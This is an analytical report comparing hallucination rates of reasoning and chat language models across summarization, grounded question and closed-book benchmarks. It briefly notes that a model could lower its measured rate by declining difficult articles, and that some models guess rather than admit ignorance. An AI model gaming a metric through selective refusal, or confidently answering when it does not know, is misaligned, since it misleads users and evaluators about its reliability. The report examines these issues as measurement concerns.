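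GPT-5 shows a clearer benefit from thinking. Raising the effort from minimal to high lowered its hallucination rate from 4.9% to 1.4%, while its summaries became 15% longer. Per 10,000 words of summary, HHEM flagged about six summaries at minimal effort and between one and two at high effort. Both settings use the same model, so differences in training data can't explain the drop.

GPT-5 was more faithful at high effort than at minimal effort, but only about as faithful as OpenAI's chat models. At minimal effort it was 2.9 points worse than GPT-4.1, a gap of more than three standard errors. OpenAI's training may have made GPT-5 less faithful when it answers directly, with thinking making up for the loss. Or a model developed to rely on thinking may do most tasks worse without it. Qwen3 did well with thinking off, so neither problem is inevitable.

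The results for GPT-5 and o4-mini are consistent with Vectara's experiment on V3, in which writing out steps before the summary lowered the hallucination rate. In every comparison on the original test that varied only the amount of thinking, more thinking either lowered the rate or made no measurable difference. All the large increases appeared in comparisons between separately trained models.

xAI's models fit the same description. Grok 4, which Vectara lists as a thinking model, had a rate of 4.8%, compared with 2.1% for the chat model Grok 3 Beta. The gap is three standard errors, but Grok 4 belongs to a newer generation and differs from Grok 3 in more than thinking. There is no entry for Grok 4 with its thinking switched off.

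### The harder test of November 2025

By late 2025 the original test could no longer separate the best models. More than 40 of them had hallucination rates between 1% and 3%, where a one-point difference between two models could plausibly be due to chance. Vectara had also published the models' summaries and their source passages, so developers could tune their models to the task. In November it launched a replacement, described in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*.

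Vectara increased the number of articles from 1,000 to 7,731 and the maximum article length to 32,000 tokens. The articles cover ten subjects, including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are what Vectara calls low-complexity texts, such as a journalist's account of living with panic attacks. The rest are high-complexity texts, such as a passage from a processor's reference manual that explains which pins the device samples at startup and what each group of pins controls. Vectara keeps the articles private so that labs can't train on them.

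The new prompt keeps the old instruction to stick to the passage and adds two stricter ones, "Do not infer" and "Do not use your internal knowledge". This removes most of the doubt about whether benign additions should count as hallucinations. A model that calls a grow house a cannabis grow house, as R1 did, would now be breaking an explicit instruction, even if the addition is sensible.

The prompt also limits a summary to 20% of the original's length. For the old test's median document, that would have been about 43 words, far below any model's average summary length in the tables above. The limit should make models more comparable, because it leaves less room for a summary like QwQ's. But Vectara doesn't describe a penalty for exceeding it, so a model that keeps to the limit may have a small advantage over one that writes more.

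Models now have a set sentence for declining to summarize an article, and Vectara calculates each model's hallucination rate only on the articles it summarized. Vectara acknowledges that a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so it also publishes answer rates. It left models that answered less than 95% of the time out of its main launch chart, but refusals can still lower the rates of models in that chart. Suppose a model declines 5% of the articles and has a rate of 10% on the rest. If it would have written unfaithful summaries for half of the articles it declined, its rate on the full set would be 12%.

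The larger sample cuts the sampling error to about a third. For two models with rates near 10%, the standard error of the gap is 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 on the old test. The original rates came from the HHEM-2.1 detector, but by May 2026 Vectara was using HHEM-2.3, a newer commercial version. Because the articles, prompt and detector all differ, a model's rates on the two tests can't be compared directly.

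### Thinking models at the launch

Vectara's discussion of the first results highlighted Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released and known for strong reasoning, which had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Vectara said "other notable thinking models" also had rates above 10%, naming Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had rates not much higher.

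The leaderboard doesn't show that thinking made the difference, because the models near the top and those above 10% aren't matched pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, whereas Gemini 3 Pro came from a later generation and was Google's most capable model at the time. Mistral's and IBM's models aren't chat versions of GPT-5 or Claude.

The division between thinking and chat models is also loose, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2 have thinking modes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can run without thinking. Vectara didn't say in its announcement which mode it used for any of them, or what reasoning effort it set for GPT-5. On the old test, changing the effort setting alone moved GPT-5's hallucination rate by 3.5 points. Vectara also named thinking models with high rates but didn't report how many chat models exceeded 10%, so readers can't tell whether thinking models were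 over-represented among the poor results.

Several of these models were also scored on the original test, and their rates there are hard to reconcile with a general weakness in reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, had a rate of 2.4%, about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 2.9%. On the new test, Flash-Lite's rate was only slightly higher, at 3.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B's was above 10%, at least four times its old rate. GPT-5 at high effort also had a lower rate than Flash-Lite on the original test and a much higher one on the new test. If reasoning made models less faithful in all circumstances, both OpenAI models should have had higher rates than Flash-Lite on the original test's short news articles too.

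Something about the new test must therefore have been harder for them than for Flash-Lite. Article length may be one reason, because Vectara found that hallucination rates generally rose with it. Rates were also consistently higher for high-complexity texts. But these are trends across models, and the announcement doesn't break them down by whether a model was thinking.

The ban on inference may matter more for reasoning models, because developers reward them for working out conclusions that a problem doesn't state. According to the processor manual, three of the pins are reserved and "should be pulled down". A reasoning model might add that this keeps the device from starting in the wrong mode. An engineer might find that helpful, but the passage doesn't give that reason, so the addition counts against the model under the new rules. A model that mostly copies sentences from the article would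 avoid the problem. Vectara didn't test this explanation, and outsiders can't check it without the articles.

The launch announcement doesn't compare the same model at two reasoning settings, unlike the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 comparisons on the old test. The high hallucination rates of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore a reason to check their summaries of long documents carefully, but they don't establish that thinking caused the errors. A matched comparison on these 7,731 articles could detect a difference of about one percentage point at rates near 10%. It would also test whether GPT-5's improvement at high effort carries over from short news items to contracts and technical manuals.

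## Human annotation and other tests with documents

Nearly all the hallucination rates so far come from one detector, HHEM, and one task, writing a short summary. If reasoning makes models less faithful to documents in general, the gaps should persist when people or other models judge the summaries, and when the task changes.

### Five annotators and 50 pairs of summaries

Vectara had five people check some of the summaries behind its January 2025 result for R1 and V3. It randomly sampled 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries. The annotators looked for hallucinations in all 100 summaries and sorted any they found into benign additions and more serious errors.

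| Annotators' verdict | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucination | 46 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| of which benign | 33 | 7 |
| of which not benign | 13 | 12 |

The annotators confirmed that R1 added more unsupported material, but 26 of the 27 extra hallucinations were benign. The two models made serious errors about equally often on these articles.

The sample can't show either model's overall hallucination rate, because Vectara drew it only from articles where HHEM flagged one model's summary but not the other's. HHEM flagged about 119 of R1's summaries and 32 of V3's, so there were between about 87 and 151 such articles out of 831, depending on how often it flagged both summaries. On the other 700 or so, both models may have made errors that HHEM missed. If 5% of R1's summaries and 3% of V3's had serious errors there, R1 would have about 14 more of them than V3, and the near-tie in the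 sample would be misleading.

The selection also put R1 at a disadvantage. HHEM's verdict matched the annotators' on 44 of the 50 R1 summaries (88%) and 35 of the 50 V3 summaries (70%). Those counts are only possible if HHEM had flagged R1's summary and passed V3's in 40 to 46 of the 50 pairs. A near-tie in serious errors despite this disadvantage is encouraging for R1. However, with only 50 summaries per model, the data are compatible with R1's rate of serious errors on such articles being anywhere from 15 percentage points lower than V3's to 19 points higher.

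The same arithmetic implies that HHEM missed hallucinations in 12 to 15 of the 19 V3 summaries where people found one, so V3's 3.9% hallucination rate is probably too low by human standards. If HHEM missed V3's errors that often across all the articles where it flagged only R1, V3's hallucination rate would roughly double.

Vectara also tested language models as judges on these summaries. With a simple prompt, the judge agreed with the annotators on 14% of R1's summaries and 63% of V3's. A judge that never flagged anything would have scored 8% and 62%. Google's FACTS prompt, which Vectara had drawn on for its January comparison, did little better, with 17% and 67%. These judges must have failed to flag serious errors as well as benign additions. Agreement of 14% is about seven summaries, so the judge with the simple prompt correctly flagged at most seven of R1's, although 13 had serious errors.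 The language-model judges in January may therefore have found only a small gap between R1 and V3 partly because they overlooked most problems in both models' summaries.

Prompting the judge to work sentence by sentence raised agreement on R1 to 78% but left it at 62% on V3. HHEM had the highest agreement overall, though Vectara chose the sample using HHEM's verdicts.

### Whether benign additions should count

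One reason to count the added details is that the prompt told the models to stick to the passage. Someone who asks what a document contains can't trace an added detail back to it, even if the detail is true. The additions also come from the model's memory, which is reliable for the home country of a famous television show but less so for obscure or recent subjects, so a model that habitually fills gaps will sometimes add something false.

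Small changes can matter too. Tamber and colleagues cite a CNN article about a plant producing paraxylene, "a reportedly carcinogenic chemical". Grok 3's summary left out "reportedly". Many readers wouldn't notice, but Tamber and colleagues point out that there isn't enough evidence that the chemical causes cancer in people or animals.

On the other side, Bao and colleagues argue that users often value the knowledge and reasoning a model contributes. A summary that names COVID-19 is more useful than one that refers to "the disease". The boundary between benign additions and hallucinations is also hard to draw. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly faithful or clearly bad. It fell to 0.58 when a "questionable" category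 was included and benign additions counted as faithful. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, it was sometimes as low as 0.

The choice of which hallucinations to count also affects how ordinary chat models rank. On FaithBench, the set of difficult articles that Bao and colleagues annotated, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had clearly unwanted hallucinations, the fourth-lowest share among ten models. When questionable and benign cases are included, its rate rises to 84% and it ties for seventh. GPT-4o has fewer unwanted hallucinations than GPT-3.5 Turbo but a slightly higher total.

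For a tool that answers questions about contracts or medical records, the strict count is the better guide, and by that count R1 was a poor choice. But R1's additions were mostly true, and benign additions are weak evidence that reasoning makes a model invent things. In the human check, R1 and V3 did not clearly differ in serious errors.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge to get closer to human judgment without having people read every new summary. FaithJudge uses a language model, currently o3-mini at high effort, to decide whether a new summary is faithful to its article. The prompt includes several earlier summaries of the same article by other models, in which people have marked the hallucinated passages and labelled them as unwanted, questionable or benign.

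To measure the judge's accuracy, Tamber and colleagues used FaithBench articles with ten annotated summaries each. They hid the labels of one summary and gave the judge the other nine as examples.

| Method | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, one claim at a time | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, no examples, FACTS prompt | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, no examples, FACTS prompt | 68.8% |
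| GPT-4o as FaithJudge | 79.5% |
| o3-mini as FaithJudge | 84.0% |

The examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by nearly 14 points. HHEM's scores may be low because it was used to help select the articles, but FaithJudge's ranking of the models was also closer to the human one. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, the HHEM leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human annotations. FaithJudge reversed six, and a random ranking would reverse about 22.

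FaithJudge often doesn't flag benign additions. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations but flagged only 34 of 84 whose worst fault was benign. It should therefore penalize a model like R1 less than HHEM does.

Its accuracy on reasoning models is also unknown. The annotated examples, and the summaries used to measure its accuracy, all come from chat models such as GPT-3.5, Llama and Mistral. If reasoning models make different kinds of mistakes, the examples may be less helpful.

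Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) applies the method to 46 models. Each model writes 222 summaries, answers 139 questions from supplied passages and writes 150 overviews of local businesses from structured data. The prompts forbid outside knowledge and inference. As of July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rates, 6.3% and 6.7%, and R1-0528 had the fourth lowest, 9.8%. All three had lower rates than GPT-4.1 (11.9%), GPT-4o (15.9%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16.0%).

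FaithJudge reverses HHEM's ranking of R1-0528 and GPT-4o. HHEM gave R1-0528 a hallucination rate of 7.7% and GPT-4o 1.5%. FaithJudge includes tasks other than summarization, but the reversal holds on summaries alone, where it flagged 12% of R1-0528's and 20% of GPT-4o's. The two benchmarks also use different articles and prompts, so the judge may not be the only cause, but R1-0528's poor ranking against GPT-4o clearly depends on the benchmark. FaithJudge has no entry for V3 or the original R1, so it can't be used to compare them, which is the comparison that started the debate.

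It does cover several other matched pairs.

| Chat model or thinking off | Reasoning model or thinking on | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 16.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking: 16.2% | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: 18.6% | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking: 18.2% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4: 19.6% | Claude Opus 4, thinking: 14.1% | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B: 19.2% | QwQ-32B: 24.7% | +5.5 |
| GPT-4.1: 11.9% | o3, medium effort: 17.8% | +5.9 |
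| GPT-4.1 mini: 15.7% | o4-mini, medium effort: 25.8% | +10.2 |

The standard error of each gap is between 2.2 and 2.6 points. The first two gaps are negligible, and the o4-mini gap is far too large to be due to chance. The other three are between two and three standard errors. Thinking didn't make any of the Claude models measurably worse, and it probably helped Opus 4. OpenAI's April 2025 reasoning models did worse than the chat models it released the same week, as they had under HHEM. However, o3's rate is only 2 points above GPT-4o's, so the size of its gap depends on which chat model it is compared with.

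The Qwen gap depends on the task. FaithJudge flagged 36% of QwQ's summaries and 21% of Qwen2.5-32B's. On the other two tasks combined, QwQ did slightly better, at 16% against 18%. These results are for the finished QwQ, while Vectara had earlier tested the preview, so the tendency to write less faithful summaries appeared in both versions and with both judges. It didn't extend to answering questions from a text.

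The absolute rates depend heavily on which model is the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses from o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 responses as hallucinated, o3-mini flagged 64 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94. The ranking of the models changed much less. All three judges, including Llama 4 Maverick itself, ranked Llama 4 Maverick last of the three.

### Questions the text does not answer

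In another kind of test, researchers give a model a document and ask about something that isn't in it. The right response is to say that the information is missing, and any specific answer is a confabulation. This avoids the dispute over benign additions, because there is no correct answer to embellish.

Lech Mazur's *confabulations* (2025) uses 201 such questions about recent articles that were not in the models' training data. Language models suggested the questions, and a person checked that the answers were not in the texts. A model could get a perfect score on these by refusing every question, so Mazur also asks 2,612 questions whose answers are in the texts and records how often the model fails to respond. The figures below are from the August 2025 update, except those for the original V3, which Mazur listed in February.

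| Model | Confabulations | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 39.1% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 7.9% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 22.3% | 8.4% |
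| o1, medium effort | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| o3, high effort | 24.8% | 4.0% |

R1 confabulated less than V3, the reverse of their order on Vectara's leaderboard. That difference is only 1.7 standard errors, but the updated versions differ by more than six standard errors, with R1-0528 confabulating a third as often as V3-0324. HHEM had scored the summaries of those two versions as almost equally faithful.

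Some of the improvement in other pairs comes from caution. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave far fewer baseless answers, but it also failed more often to answer questions that the text answered. The same is true of o1 compared with GPT-4o. Caution can't explain the results for the original R1 or for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, because they did better on both measures.

o3 is the exception. It confabulated about as often as GPT-4o and more than twice as often as o1, while rarely failing to answer. This looks like a greater willingness to answer in general.

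Thinking may help here because the task is essentially a search. A model can use its reasoning trace to go through the document, notice that the answer isn't there and revise its answer. A request for a summary gives it no comparable reason to check each detail. Mazur didn't test this explanation. He also kept only questions on which at least one model had confabulated, so the rates are useful for comparing models but are much higher than users would normally see.

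### Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark

Google's benchmark uses longer documents and more varied requests. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can run to 32,000. Requests include summarizing, finding facts, comparing concepts and explaining effects, and the model must use only the document. A response counts as accurate if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support, so a higher score is better. The first version averages the verdicts of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

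*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

| Version | Chat model or thinking off | Reasoning model or thinking on | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o: 78.8% | o1-preview: 61.7% | −17.1 |
| 1 | GPT-4o mini: 71.0% | o1-mini: 62.0% | −9.0 |
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 84.1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking: 86.8% | +2.7 |
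| 2 | GPT-4.1: 45.6% | o3: 36.2% | −9.4 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview is the strongest evidence in any of these document tests that a reasoning model can be less faithful than its chat counterpart. The gap is many times the sampling error and appeared with all three judges, at 13 points with Claude, 17 with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4o. Judges rated their own model's answers about 3 points higher on average, which may have widened the gap with GPT-4o as judge but is far too little to explain it. Evasive answers don't explain the gap either, because it was 17.7 points before Jacovi and colleagues disqualified responses that failed to address the request. Length could still be a factor, since o1-preview wrote longer summaries than GPT-4o on Vectara's test.

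On short articles, o1-mini was slightly more faithful than GPT-4o mini as measured by HHEM. On the long documents here it was 9 points worse, so doing well on short texts evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on long ones.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) reports scores for Flash-Lite with thinking off and on. Thinking raised the share of accurate responses by 2.7 points, about two standard errors.

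On the second version, o4-mini scored 29.3%, even lower than o3, but GPT-5 scored 69.6%, 24 points above GPT-4.1. GPT-5 was also one of the two judges, but self-preference of the size Jacovi and colleagues measured would explain only a small part of its lead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on scored 61.8%. Cheng and colleagues tested no model with thinking both on and off, so these results can't isolate the effect of thinking. But they do rule out that reasoning models as a group stick less closely to a document than GPT-4.1 does.

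The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 responses that people had marked as ungrounded, and GPT-5 caught 46. Both were right less often than a judge that approved every response, which would have been right 79% of the time but caught no errors. Such judges can still reveal a gap of 10 points between models, but a difference of 2 or 3 points could reflect the judges' biases as much as the models' behavior.

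### Gaps that persist across judges and tasks

The hallucination gap between R1 and V3 depends on the judge and the task. R1 hallucinates much more than V3 if benign additions count, but it is uncertain whether there is a gap if only serious errors count. On questions that the text doesn't answer, R1 hallucinates less than V3. None of these other tests clearly shows that thinking makes Gemini or Claude less faithful, and several show that it makes them more faithful. QwQ's summaries are less faithful under both HHEM and FaithJudge, but QwQ is not less faithful on FaithJudge's other tasks.

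The problem is most persistent in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They did worse than GPT-4.1 or its smaller version on HHEM and FaithJudge, and o3 also did worse than GPT-4.1 on FACTS Grounding. Benign additions alone are unlikely to explain this, since FaithJudge often does not penalize them. But GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.1 on FACTS Grounding, so the weakness seems specific to particular models rather than inherent to reasoning.

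## Factual questions answered from memory

Closed-book questions have no source text, so the dispute over benign additions doesn't arise. The difficulty is how to treat questions that a model declines to answer. This explains much of the apparent conflict between OpenAI's finding that o3 gave more false answers than o1 and DeepSeek's finding that R1 did better than V3.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek measured

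OpenAI's April 2025 report gives SimpleQA and PersonQA results for reasoning models only. PersonQA is a set of questions about publicly available facts about people. PersonQA results for two chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, come from the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), published two months earlier. SimpleQA results for the same two models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*.

OpenAI doesn't make clear whether its hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted answers. If accuracy and the hallucination rate were both shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, but o1's PersonQA figures from April add up to 63%. Both are probably shares of all questions, and the other 37% would then be mostly questions the model declined to answer.

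| Model | Kind | PersonQA: right / wrong / neither (%) | SimpleQA: right / wrong / neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat | 28 / 52 / 20 | 38 / 62 / 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | chat | 78 / 19 / 3 | 63 / 37 / 0 |
| o1, February | reasoning | 55 / 20 / 25 | 47 / 44 / 9 |
| o1, April | reasoning | 47 / 16 / 37 | 47 / 44 / 9 |
| o3 | reasoning | 59 / 33 / 8 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 36 / 48 / 16 | 20 / 79 / 1 |

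In April, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1 on PersonQA, but it also gave more right ones. For every 100 questions, it attempted about 29 more than o1, which led to 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI gave the same explanation, writing that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", but added that the cause needed more research.

About 75% of o1's attempts on PersonQA were right, but right answers made up only 41% of the net increase in attempts from o1 to o3. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, o3 outscores o1 on PersonQA only when *k* is below 12/17, or about 0.7. On SimpleQA, o3 attempted nine more questions per 100 than o1 and got two more right and seven more wrong, so *k* would have to be below about 0.3.

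However, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, did better on both tests than GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model it is matched with. By OpenAI's own figures, o1 answered more questions correctly and gave fewer wrong answers, 20% against 52% on PersonQA and 44% against 62% on SimpleQA. The later o3 gave more wrong answers than o1 but still fewer than GPT-4o on both tests.

Recall errors can also be reduced without reasoning. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, does not reason before answering, but it gave about as few wrong answers on PersonQA as o1 and many more right ones. OpenAI attributes its broader knowledge to larger-scale training on text. OpenAI also expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 and o3 because smaller models know less about the world.

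*DeepSeek-R1* gives R1's accuracy on SimpleQA but doesn't divide the remaining responses into wrong answers and abstentions, so R1 could have given either more or fewer wrong answers than V3. The report therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's, in which o3 was also more accurate than its predecessor.

A model's accuracy can also fall because it declines more questions, even if it doesn't get more wrong. DeepSeek's last round of training raised R1's SimpleQA score from 24.9% to 30.1%, but its score on a Chinese version of the test fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. That round rewarded harmless answers as well as helpful and correct ones. R1 may have started declining some Chinese questions or getting them wrong, and the published scores don't distinguish between the two.

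### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience reports both halves for many labs' models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the benchmark without giving the models search or other tools. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and an automated process removed or revised questions that were ambiguous or too easy. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 may favor models from its family.

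In one question, models must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. The prompt tells models to be clear when they don't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that guesses therefore violates the instructions. The benchmark's hallucination rate measures how often this happens. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct.

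The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. That would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at the launch in November 2025, because only three scored above zero. GPT-5 scores roughly −10 with a hallucination rate of 81%, Grok 4 roughly 0 with 64%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku roughly −6 with 26%. Haiku guessed least often of these three but scored below Grok 4, which answered many more questions correctly.

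Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%, which means it answered about 31% of the questions incorrectly. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to accuracy.

### Separately trained pairs

By March 2026 the leaderboard had more than 200 entries, including the models in the early dispute. In the table, "wrong" is the share of all 6,000 questions that a model answered incorrectly, calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues publish.

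| Chat model | Right / wrong / hallucination rate (%) | Reasoning model | Right / wrong / hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 / 67 / 89 | R1 | 31 / 62 / 90 |
| V3-0324 | 22 / 60 / 77 | R1-0528 | 31 / 58 / 84 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 24 / 45 / 59 | o1 | 35 / 45 / 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 / 60 / 80 | o3 | 38 / 54 / 87 |

These figures include what DeepSeek left out, though for different questions. R1 answered more questions correctly from memory than V3 and gave fewer wrong answers. When it couldn't answer correctly, it guessed about as often as V3. However, HHEM flagged nearly four times as many of R1's summaries as V3's.

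In the other three pairs, the reasoning model has a hallucination rate 7 to 10 points higher than its chat counterpart, but it didn't give more wrong answers overall. The reasoning models answered more questions correctly, which left fewer they could get wrong, and they gave wrong answers to a larger share of those. For example, o3 is less likely than GPT-4.1 to give a false answer to a question from this set, but when it can't answer correctly, it is also less likely to admit that.

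The leaderboard also supports OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3. o3 answered 38% of all questions correctly and 54% incorrectly, compared with 35% and 45% for o1. A different company found the same pattern with its own questions, so it was not limited to PersonQA.

### Models listed with and without reasoning

On the March 2026 leaderboard, models with and without reasoning appear at both ends of the range of hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku without reasoning had the lowest rate (25%), followed closely by Grok 3 mini with reasoning (25%) and Haiku with reasoning (26%). The two highest rates were from Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model (99%), and LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a small reasoning model (97%).

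A stronger test compares the same model with and without reasoning. Artificial Analysis ran 44 models both ways, not counting nine pairs of Qwen models that Alibaba released as separate thinking and non-thinking versions. Where the leaderboard lists several levels of reasoning effort for a model, the counts below use the highest.

With reasoning on, accuracy rose in 40 of the 44 models. The hallucination rate fell in 24 and rose in 20. It fell by an average of 1.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points. Wrong answers as a share of all questions fell in 28 models and rose in 16. Whether reasoning made a model more likely to guess therefore depended on the model.

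Most of the individual changes are too large to be due to chance, because with 6,000 questions the standard error of each change is about one point or less. This table shows some of the largest falls and rises.

| Model | Right, without → with reasoning (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29 → 38 | 64 → 32 | 90 → 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 → 25 | 69 → 53 | 93 → 71 |
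| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 → 46 | 42 → 33 | 76 → 61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 → 28 | 38 → 28 | 52 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24 → 33 | 71 → 54 | 93 → 82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 17 → 25 | 68 → 54 | 82 → 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 → 54 | 49 → 42 | 90 → 92 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24 → 31 | 60 → 61 | 80 → 89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23 → 34 | 37 → 42 | 48 → 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 → 44 | 43 → 45 | 61 → 80 |
| GLM-4.6 | 21 → 27 | 52 → 69 | 66 → 95 |

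Whether the hallucination rate rose or fell with reasoning varied mainly by lab. The rate fell in six of seven Claude models and rose by only 1.5 points in the other, Claude 4.5 Haiku. It fell in all four DeepSeek models and both Grok models. It usually rose in models from smaller developers, for example by 14 and 15 points in the two Hermes 4 models and by 16 in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash.

Reasoning can have opposite effects on models from the same lab. It cut GPT-5.1's hallucination rate by 39 points and raised GPT-5.2's by 19, although at medium effort GPT-5.2's rate was the same as without reasoning. It raised the rate for Z AI's GLM-4.6 by 29 points but lowered it by 10 for the successor, GLM-5. These reversals between neighboring versions are easier to explain if the versions were trained differently on when to give up than if long reasoning by itself makes models overconfident.

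This effect is clearest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because reasoning left its accuracy almost unchanged. With reasoning, it gave ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, and nearly all of those became abstentions or partial answers. Reasoning also made the model more cautious on Mazur's test, which asked about information missing from a document.

### How far the rate can fall in a reasoning model

Google's models show that a reasoning model can become much more cautious with almost no loss of accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly at high effort and had a hallucination rate of 91%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 50%. Wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 22%.

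Google's next generation of models reduced hallucination much further. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Both entries are labelled with a reasoning effort, so these are reasoning models, and they almost always decline to answer when they can't answer correctly. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier version, but that could hardly explain a drop this large.

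Labs don't seem to commonly get such results by training on the 10% of questions that are public. Across the 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, but it isn't the model that guesses least. It answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. The wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is near 57%. A user is still much less likely to get a false answer from it than from most of the models in the tables above, because it answers so many more questions correctly.

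A model that knows little can also have a very low hallucination rate if it declines nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to. On a later version of the original leaderboard, Jackson and colleagues list MiniCPM5-1B, run without reasoning, at 1%. Reasoning and non-reasoning models have each had both the lowest and the highest hallucination rates at different times.

### Questions about things that don't exist

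A model can guess correctly on an ordinary factual question, which makes it hard to tell whether it makes few errors because it is cautious or because it knows the answers. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions about things that don't exist. Any specific information a model gives about them is invented, so the hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model doesn't abstain.

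Jung and Gonen made the names by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", whose first word combines parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule". Other names include "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". They searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded every name that appeared in it, leaving 62,411. A web search suggested that about 5% of a sample of these existed outside the collection, but removing those didn't change the findings.

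For each name, they asked either whether the thing existed or, presupposing that it did, what it meant, when it appeared or where it happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer as an abstention or not, and it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

The rates below come from two subsets with 2,260 names in all. Each rate is an average over invented terms and invented events, places and works.

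| Model | Kind | Asked whether it exists | Asked for its meaning, date or place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | reasoning | 4% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | reasoning | 3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning (distilled) | 12% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 11% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | thinking on or off | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | chat | 40% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | chat | 24% | 39% |
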